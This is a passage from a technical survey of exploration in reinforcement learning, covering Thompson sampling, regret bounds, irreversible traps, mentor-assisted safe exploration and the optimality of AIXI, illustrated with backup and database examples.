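An agent that follows these steps picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given what the agent knows. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports that with yes-or-no rewards and a uniform prior, the method's regret matches the Lai and Robbins limit for large T.

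Neither method is Bayes-optimal. In the backup example, Thompson sampling tries the new tool with probability 0.3 each time until it has tried it once. Over ten backups, it averages about 5.82, against 6.15 for trying the tool straight away. It falls short of the informed agent by about 0.68, a little under twice the unavoidable 0.35. This fits a result the same survey reports for two-armed bandits, where, on average over the prior, Thompson sampling picks the inferior arm at most twice as often as the best possible policy. The upper-confidence agent would retry a useless new tool in the fifth round, because its formula doesn't use the fact that one trial is enough to judge the tool.

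Thompson sampling extends to problems with many states. The agent draws a complete model, follows the best policy for that model until the end of the episode, and then updates its beliefs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that a language agent that used this method learned efficiently in the word game Wordle. However, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) notes that language models without targeted training often explore poorly even in bandit problems.

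### When actions change the state

In a Markov decision process, a poor choice can leave the agent in a bad state for many steps, so the regret bound must account for how long recovery takes. Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved a well-known bound of this kind in 2010. Their agent keeps a confidence region of models that fit its data, picks the most favourable model in the region, and follows the best policy for that model. It recalculates the region whenever it has doubled its experience of some action in some state. A robust planner could use the same region but would plan for the least favourable model.

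If there are S states and A actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with high probability, at most of the order of

D · S · √(A · T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. D is the diameter of the environment. To find it, take the expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, and then take the largest such number over all pairs of states. Jaksch and coauthors also showed that no algorithm can get below the order of √(D · S · A · T) in every environment.

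In the database problem, the service comes back with probability 0.2 a day, so recovery takes five days on average. If the agent runs every change and 5% have a hidden dependency, getting from a working service to an outage takes 20 days on average. The diameter is therefore 20, even though nobody wants an outage. The definition covers all pairs of states because the agent doesn't know beforehand which states are worth reaching.

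A finite diameter D means that the agent can get from any state to any other. If an outage destroyed the only copy of the data, no policy could return the agent to a state where the data exists, so D would be infinite and the bound would be useless. Exploration in an environment with such a trap needs a different analysis.

### What the Bayesian and worst-case standards guarantee

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average reward over the environments in the prior, weighted by their probabilities, but it may do badly in the environment the agent is actually in. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of only 0.05 to the new tool being good. With fewer than 20 backups left, the Bayes-optimal policy is never to try it. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the agent never tries it however long it runs. If the tool is good, the agent loses 0.5 on every backup, and more backups don't correct its belief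 because its policy never collects evidence about the tool.

Priors also matter for Thompson sampling. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a result for two arms and two possible models in which regret can be on the order of √(T/p) when p, the prior probability of the true model, is small. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies √(T/p) by ten.

A worst-case regret bound doesn't depend on a prior and holds in every environment of the given kind, but it can be uninformative when there are few rounds. For two arms and ten rounds, Kosoy's upper bound is about 60, although an agent with rewards between −1 and 1 can't lose more than 20. The bound doesn't drop below the largest possible loss until about 170 rounds. It is therefore no use to an agent that has only ten backups to make, whereas the Bayesian calculation still gives an answer, though possibly a poor one.

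With enough time, the conflict between the standards may disappear. *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* constructs upper-confidence rules that are asymptotically optimal by both standards for a common family of reward distributions. So the choice of standard matters most for agents with short tasks or heavy discounting.

A guarantee on regret is also very different from a guarantee on reward. Suppose the agent allows the probability of a good new tool to be anything from 0 to 0.3 and applies maximin expected utility. In the worst case the probability is 0, and over ten backups trying the tool once earns 4.5 while never trying it earns 5, so the agent never explores. It wouldn't explore over a million backups either, because the trial still loses 0.5 in that case. Over ten backups, it would explore only if the lower limit were above 1/11. Minimax regret leads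 the agent to try the tool, since the trial risks a regret of 0.5 and never trying risks 5. Appel and Kosoy use a standard that combines the two kinds of guarantee when hypotheses describe only part of the environment.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested almost the same choice. Their agents learned from a fixed dataset that covered only one arm, whose average reward was 0.5. Agents with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose this familiar arm. A Bayesian agent tried the other arm when deployed and kept whichever seemed better. It did slightly worse than the cautious agents when the unfamiliar arm was worse, and much better when that arm was better.

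The records contained nothing about the second arm, so the Bayesian agent's belief about it came from how a group of neural networks happened to extend the data. The agent's success depended on those networks disagreeing widely enough to include both good and bad values. Ni and colleagues also applied their approach to 33 larger datasets, mostly simulated control tasks. Overall, the approach was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it beat the best previous results on seven datasets. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, as one would expect, since an agent has more to gain from untried actions when the familiar ones are bad.

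### Why the best policy in training can fail on new cases

Not knowing the environment also limits how well an agent can do after training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot that feeds the otters in different zoos. It can find them by looking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. If it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, although that is the worse strategy in every zoo it trained on.

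The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But a robot with limited training doesn't know how to interpret every map, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Each episode begins with a random draw of an environment from the agent's posterior, and the agent has to act without seeing which one was drawn. If the prior is correct, a policy's average reward in this process equals its expected reward in new cases.

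Ghosh and colleagues proved that the Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. For example, if only one of two tools works and the manual identifies it, reading the manual wastes time for an agent that already knows which tool works, whichever it is, but may be the best first step for an agent that doesn't know. They also showed that a policy that is optimal in many of the possible environments can do arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal one.

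They illustrated the problem with a task in which an agent guesses what an image shows until it is right and loses 1 for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to repeat the same answer for a given image. This is optimal for images it knows, but when it got a new image wrong, it repeated the mistake indefinitely. Suppose the agent assigns three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it tries them in that order, it makes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses has to pick at random to be sure of finishing, and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average at best. An agent that always gives the most likely label never finishes in 40% of cases.

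For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them in a way that keeps any action that at least one policy favours. On four video games with 200 training levels each, this method did better on new levels than PPO, a standard training algorithm, in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, and the combined policy avoided this. Earlier work had found a large gap between training and test results in all four games, so they are favourable cases for the method. The method is also a rough approximation, because it uses four policies to represent the whole posterior. The theory behind it covers only policies without memory, which can hedge between actions but can't eliminate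 wrong answers one by one.

Later work has tried other ways to prepare an agent for unfamiliar cases. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) adds a phase of pure exploration to training episodes, so that the agent learns to act from a wider range of situations. In a first-person maze, this clearly improved performance in new cases and left training performance about the same.

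In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayes-adaptive approach to language models that solve mathematical problems. They treat each candidate answer as a hypothesis about the environment and train the model to change strategy when the evidence no longer supports its current one. Their method scored higher than standard training on several benchmarks while using up to 50% fewer tokens, the small units of text a model produces.

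They also proved that an agent that adapts can do exponentially better than one that can't. If four answers are equally likely, an agent that finds out after each attempt whether it was right will always find the right answer eventually, while an agent that commits to one answer succeeds a quarter of the time. The advantage doubles whenever the number of candidates doubles, but so does the number of attempts the adaptive agent may need. The proof also assumes feedback after each attempt. A model working on a new problem doesn't receive any, so it has to judge for itself whether an answer is right.

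## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some mistakes put an agent in a trap, a situation it can't leave, such as having deleted the only copy of a database. If an environment may contain traps, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without further assumptions or outside help.

### The two doors

Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a room that gives 0. In the other environment, the doors are swapped. Neither room has an exit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "Heaven or Hell".

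Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left door. It has seen nothing yet that differs between the environments, so p is the same in both. The best policy earns 1 per step. The agent earns p per step on average in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so its average regret is 1 − p in the first and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of exactly 1/2 in both, and any other policy does worse in one of them. For any number of steps T, the agent's cumulative regret is at least T/2 in one of the environments.

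The agent learns which environment it is in from its first reward. In a two-armed bandit with the same rewards, it would then switch arms if necessary and lose at most 1 in total. Here it cannot switch after going through the wrong door, so the environments in the proof lack the finite diameter that ordinary regret bounds for Markov decision processes assume.

Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general trap-free environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring by trying random actions. Agents designed to be optimal in the long run in every computable environment similarly risk destroying themselves.

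### Assuming that the agent can recover or already knows the danger

The most common way to avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes is to assume that the agent can leave every state, or that someone resets the environment after each episode. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a simulator, but they fail when the agent works on a real database.

Some researchers make the same assumption less visibly by redefining regret. They compare the agent with the best policy starting from the states the agent has reached. Behind the wrong door, every policy earns 0, so an agent there has no further regret. Plaut and colleagues object that this definition counts an agent in Hell as successful.

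Another option is to give the agent prior knowledge of what is dangerous. If the agent's prior probability that the left door is good is 90%, the Bayes-optimal policy is to open it, and the agent loses everything in the other 10% of cases. If the prior is wrong, no evidence can correct it in time. Developers can also supply a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. But a rule against deleting backups doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the key that decrypts them.

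Kosoy argues that the problem can't be solved without prior knowledge, but that this is a mild requirement for tasks people can already do, because they have the knowledge. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which is a reason to let the agent ask people questions.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

An agent can also plan for the worst model it considers plausible. If it treats every conceivable model as plausible, though, it can't do anything, because some model makes each action disastrous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit the pessimism with a parameter β between 0 and 1 and add a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, their agent does the following:

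1. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what following the mentor would be worth.
4. If this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

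Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the environment where the good door is on the left. With β = 0.8, it keeps only that model and opens the left door. With β = 0.95, it keeps both models, so each door has a worst case of 0 and the agent asks the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking tends to 0. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that the agent's models are able to detect. With probability at least

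1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action. Here w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof imagines a second model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and c is the prior probability of this model divided by w. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the second model in its set. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent avoids it or asks.

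This explains why the agent can avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. But the guarantee may require a lot of pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of at least 0.9999999, and with β = 0.95 the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter note that w can become much larger if the mentor acts alone for a while first, but that doesn't change c.

Raising β makes the agent ask its mentor more often and distrust anything new, whether good or bad. An agent with a high β won't be the first to move a database to a better system, but it may do so after the mentor has done it once.

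The guarantee covers only who takes the last step. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions worth 1 and 1/2. For any β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone. If β is close to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor usually makes the choice that takes the observer past 99%, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close. A real disaster could happen in the same way, with the mentor taking the last step.

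The method also has no bounds for a finite number of steps, is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models, and requires the true model to be among the agent's hypotheses.

### Learning from a mentor with a limited number of questions

Kosoy's 2019 paper gives bounds for finite planning horizons. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each consisting of a Markov decision process and a policy for the advisor. There are finitely many states and actions, and nobody resets the environment. The agent doesn't need a measure of similarity between situations, because its hypotheses connect what the advisor does in one state with what is safe in others. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has at least a small probability ε of taking a best action.

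The algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent delegates the step to the advisor, then updates its beliefs based on the advisor's action and its result. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. In the two-door example, the advisor never opens the right-hand door under one hypothesis and never opens the left-hand door under the other, so the agent delegates. The advisor opens the good door, and the agent does not need to delegate again.

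As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average regret is on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is typically on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 16 times as long, the regret bound halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so the agent can do much better than its advisor, who may choose at random among safe actions. But the bounds worsen quickly as the number of hypotheses grows, and the designer must choose the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular γ.

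A finite list of states is unrealistic if the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore describes each situation by n numbers. The agent's payoff in each round is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability that it gets through all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's. The agent never sees its payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions.

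The agent can transfer knowledge between situations under an assumption called "local generalization". The assumption is that if the agent in situation x takes the mentor's action for situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

This isn't enough. They prove that if the mentor answers questions in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, the worst-case regret of any algorithm tends to 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. In the proof, an adversary divides the situations into many small sections and picks the safe action for each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. Each wrong action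 adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that has asked about few of the sections guesses wrong in about half the rounds, and after 500,000 wrong actions its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a class that an agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues use either of two standard conditions. One limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The other limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way, and also requires that the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. The algorithm then works as follows:

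1. Give each candidate for the mentor's policy a weight.
2. In each round, draw a candidate according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it isn't similar enough, ask the mentor.
4. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
5. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor anyway and lower the weights of the candidates that disagree.

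The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and Step 3 limits how bad each mistake is, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

### Average and total risk

In ordinary learning theory, an agent learns successfully if its average regret per round tends to 0. This standard is far too weak for catastrophes. Suppose an agent runs for T rounds and has a 1/√T chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. If T is 100, the risk is 10% per round, and the agent has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. If T is 10,000, the risk is only 1% per round, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero.

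The total chance of catastrophe over T rounds tends to 0 as T grows only if the risk per round falls faster than 1/T. Plaut and colleagues achieve this, relative to the mentor, by making the agent more careful when its developers set it up for a longer run. Some risk remains throughout the run. The guarantee is worth little if the mentor is also likely to cause a catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues added ordinary rewards in the 2025 paper, and total damage matters for these too. The agent acts in a Markov decision process with infinitely many states and no resets, and its regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same state. Local generalization now applies to where an action leads. A mistake may put the agent in a state where it loses up to 1 unit of reward at every remaining step, so the bound on lost reward is roughly T times the bound on total damage. If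 total damage tends to 0, the average reward lost per step does too.

For n = 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at random in about 3% of steps and treats a situation as familiar if it is within 0.001 of a suitable earlier one. It makes about 32 mistakes and loses at most 0.001 on each, for a total of about 0.03. Multiplying this total by the million steps gives a regret of about 32,000. In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

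These rates get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The table applies them to a million steps, again without constants or logarithms, so only the trend is meaningful.

| Dimensions n | Added chance of catastrophe (2024) | Questions (2024) | Lost reward, and also questions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

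With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor for help in more than half of all steps, and a useful description of a database would need many more than ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably.

The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly. The commands to delete a test database and the live one may differ by a single word. If the agent rates them as similar, it will treat deleting the live database as familiar after seeing the mentor delete the test one.

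### Whether irreversible failure makes information harmful

The mentor's information helps because it arrives before the agent acts. Opening a door also gives perfect information, but too late to use. If a sign names the good door correctly 80% of the time, reading it first raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 80%. Waiting for information can even be better than acting immediately. With γ = 0.9, opening a door at random is worth 5, while waiting a step for a reliable report is worth 9. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar point in 1974 about building on natural land that nobody could later restore.

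The standard result is that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it optimally, because the agent could always ignore it. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for sequences of decisions, and the proof does not assume that mistakes can be undone.

In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) claims that more information can do harm when failure is permanent. The paper studies games in which players act on shared beliefs about a hidden state, and some of their actions can cause a permanent collapse. For example, suppose depositors ruin a bank by withdrawing their money whenever they believe the probability that it is sound is below 50%. If they start at 60% and hear nothing, the bank survives. If they receive a perfectly accurate report, they ruin the bank in the 40% of cases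 where the news is bad. Kirk concludes that players may need to keep their information vague to survive.

The claim depends on several premises:

- The players' strategy stays fixed when their information improves.
- A small change in belief can trigger an abrupt switch to an action that causes failure.
- Everyone relies on the same public information and can't privately get more.
- Success means survival, whatever else the players gain.

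Even then, the starting belief matters. If the depositors start with a belief of 40%, the bank fails for certain without the report and survives 40% of the time with it. Kirk's argument needs the chance of survival to be concave around the threshold, meaning that survival at an average belief is at least as likely as the average over more extreme beliefs. The paper only sketches a proof of this, and the bank above is a counterexample. Kirk's worked example also contains an error. Players withdraw if their signal falls below a cutoff, which is lower than the value that signals approach when the system is sound. As the noise vanishes, the probability that a player withdraws from a sound system tends to 0, but Kirk concludes that the probability of failure tends to 1.

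Irreversibility also isn't the reason better data can hurt, though it makes a bad reaction to information more harmful. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better data can hurt under a fixed decision rule exactly when the rule's expected loss isn't concave in the belief. A rule that always chooses the best action for the current belief has concave expected loss, so better data can't hurt on average, whether or not mistakes are permanent. In games, information can be harmful for strategic reasons, as *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows for the player who receives a message.

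The premise about survival can mislead even when a single agent chooses optimally. Suppose the database agent puts the probability of a hidden dependency at 0.55 and defers, for a utility of 40. A free scan would change this probability to 0.1 or 1, with equal chances. At 0.1 the agent would run the change, and at 1 it would still defer. The scan raises its expected utility to 56.4, but it also raises the chance of an outage from 0 to 5%. If the company finds that risk unacceptable, it should assign outages a lower utility than −100 instead of withholding the scan.

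### What to settle before an agent explores

Whether a mistake is irreversible depends on who is available to repair it. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the agent can't recover by itself, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. In simulated control tasks, their agents learned to recognise such states and ask a person for a reset. On the harder tasks, they needed about 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But the agents learned partly by getting stuck, which is acceptable only if someone can put the object back. A company can often make damage to a database repairable by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, but a backup can't undo a leak of customer records.

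Xie and colleagues reduce the work of labelling irreversible states by noting that, until someone intervenes, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state in a record of 1,000 steps by checking about ten of them, halving the range each time. This works only after the event. Before it, the agent relies on a mentor's judgement, and Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. Asking a mentor to act is therefore safer than asking them to approve the agent's plan.

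Finally, the company has to weigh asking for help against exploring without it. Asking 32,000 questions at five minutes each would take over 2,600 hours, so exploring without help can be worthwhile if the risk is small enough. Suppose the database agent expects a total reward of 741 from always testing changes, and a new procedure would add 5 a day. At γ = 0.9, this gain is worth 50. If the procedure might instead destroy the database and all future reward, it is worth trying only if the probability of that is below 50 / (50 + 741), or about 6.3%. This threshold is useful only if someone can estimate the risk without trying the procedure on the database. A similar threshold can be used to decide when a language model should defer to a person, if the model's stated probabilities are accurate.

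## Agents meant to do well in every computable environment

A Bayesian agent can converge on the true environment only if that environment is among its hypotheses. One way to meet this condition is to include every hypothesis that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. If the physical world is computable, perhaps with the help of random numbers, AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment.

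### How AIXI chooses

AIXI needs a prior over infinitely many environments. Hutter took it from Ray Solomonoff's work on predicting sequences. It relies on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, as its reference machine. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates environment ν on this machine, the environment's prior weight is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

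Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The agent's prediction for a series of observations and rewards e, given its actions a, is the mixture

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | a), summed over all the environments.

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, so it is Bayes-optimal for a very broad prior. In the results below, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its rewards.

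No program can compute AIXI, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable and falls outside the first AIXI's hypotheses. Theorists address this problem with a device called a reflective oracle.

For pure prediction, the choice of reference machine matters little. If the data come from a deterministic program, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of that program's length, and a different machine changes the length only by a constant. This partly carries over to AIXI, whose estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value with probability 1. But the result covers only the actions AIXI takes, so an AIXI that always defers to a person may never learn how much reward running a change would earn.

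### Priors that prevent learning

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of reference machine can matter as much as how far ahead the agent looks, which Hutter had called in 2000 the "only significant arbitrariness" in his model.

Their "indifference prior" is for an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. They construct a machine that reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the simulated environment. All strings of m bits have the same weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1 whatever the agent does, and learning one step's bit reveals nothing about the next. The agent's actions therefore don't affect its expected rewards, and every policy is optimal.

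The "dogmatic prior" also works for agents with no fixed lifetime. For any computable policy, such as always deferring, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. The result still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it counts as a universal prior.

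With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns the threat a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%, so it expects at most about 0.0099 from any departure. If deferring earns 0.4 per step, the agent keeps deferring, even if running changes would earn 0.9. Both parts of the mixture make the same predictions while it defers, so nothing it observes can lower that probability. The agent will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

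The pessimistic agent in the previous section avoids unfamiliar disasters because of a very similar hypothesis. Such a hypothesis is useful if the danger is real, but otherwise it severely limits what the agent can do, and the agent can't find out whether the danger is real without taking the risk.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. It can also keep the agent on one arm of a bandit forever, as long as that arm gives some reward. One exception is an agent that maximizes only the next reward, since later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Another is a Markov decision process where the agent can always get from any state to any other. There, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best policy if the agent plans further and further ahead over time.

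Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural choices, but a natural one is difficult to define. An obvious test is whether the machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other using short translation programs. The indifference prior does badly on this test because the bound on the program's length in one direction is m bits, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. The dogmatic prior does much better. With ε = 0.01, seven extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one, and the translation in the other direction is short if the policy is simple. The test also requires someone to choose which machine counts as ordinary.

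### Scores and comparisons across all environments

Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, with the universal prior as weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π).

AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this score, so no agent can score higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit of the measure, while noting that neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

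However, AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the agent and the score use the same reference machine. Discounting makes rewards after some step k almost irrelevant, so a program that stores a bad policy's first k actions in a table can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a dogmatic prior for such a program, and AIXI then also scores close to the lowest possible on the original machine. AIXI scores almost 0 if it is left unchanged and the score instead puts nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards every other first action forever. On a suitable machine, a program that does nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

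Pareto optimality doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy does. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses A's action and 0 forever if it chooses any other. B does worse than A there, so B doesn't do at least as well in every environment. This environment needs to store only a finite history and one action, so the argument works even if A isn't computable.

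### Optimality in the long run

Another standard compares the agent with the best policy for its actual environment, after it has had time to learn. Let V*(h) be the best achievable value after history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions for a class of environments:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V(h) tends to 0 in every environment of the class.
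- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far tends to 0 in every environment of the class.

A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, provided that they become rare enough.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. In 2010, Orseau disproved this (*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*) and extended the result to any fixed prior, so choosing a better reference machine can't solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof works by showing AIXI eventually stops exploring.

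*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this happens, which we can retell with backup tools. The old tool earns 0.5 per day. The new one earns 0 until someone fixes it and 1 per day from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/4 to the new tool already working and 1/2 to nobody ever fixing it, and spreads the rest over later days. At γ = 0.9, trying the new tool on the first day is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the old one, so the agent should try it. But if a trial on day 100 fails, the probability that the tool will never work rises to 102/103. Any later trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If someone fixes the tool on day 1,000, the agent misses out on an extra 0.5 a day from then on.

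Lattimore and Hutter studied whether any other agent could do better in all deterministic computable environments. They proved that:

- no policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable;
- no computable policy is even weakly optimal;
- with ordinary discounting by a factor γ, some weakly optimal policies exist;
- with some discount functions that make the agent look further ahead as it ages, none exist.

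For the first result, suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. At γ = 0.9, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" three times in a row, because each such run loses too much reward. Now change the environment so that, after that time, the third "down" in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing "down". The agent never discovers this and stays at 0.5 or less, while an agent that knew about the change could get 0.81. For the second result, the environment runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program picks, so the agent always gets 0. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is usually so hostile, but note that another learning agent could be.

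Their weakly optimal policy goes through a list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits everything observed so far is the true one. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln t steps. The bursts become rare enough to reduce average reward very little, and long enough to expose any important error in the model. This policy isn't computable, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a weakly optimal agent that is computable in the limit. A program can keep revising its output until it settles on the action that agent would take, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

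The impossibility of strong optimality applies only to deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent that chooses partly at random can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, if it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages. Randomness helps because the probability of exploring can shrink to 0 without exploration ever ending. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and will always explore again.

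Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length m, each designed to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. At each step of an expedition, it takes the exploratory action with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from the whole expedition, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). Because the prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, the agent has a finite amount to learn, and its exploration fades as it learns. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that ends up within a chosen distance ε of optimal without maintaining a model of its environment, provided its hypotheses contain a grain of truth.

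### Why a long-run optimal agent must try everything

Inq's guarantee holds even in environments with traps because asymptotic optimality, like the redefined regret in the previous section, compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Cohen and colleagues (2020) show that this standard also leads agents towards such traps.

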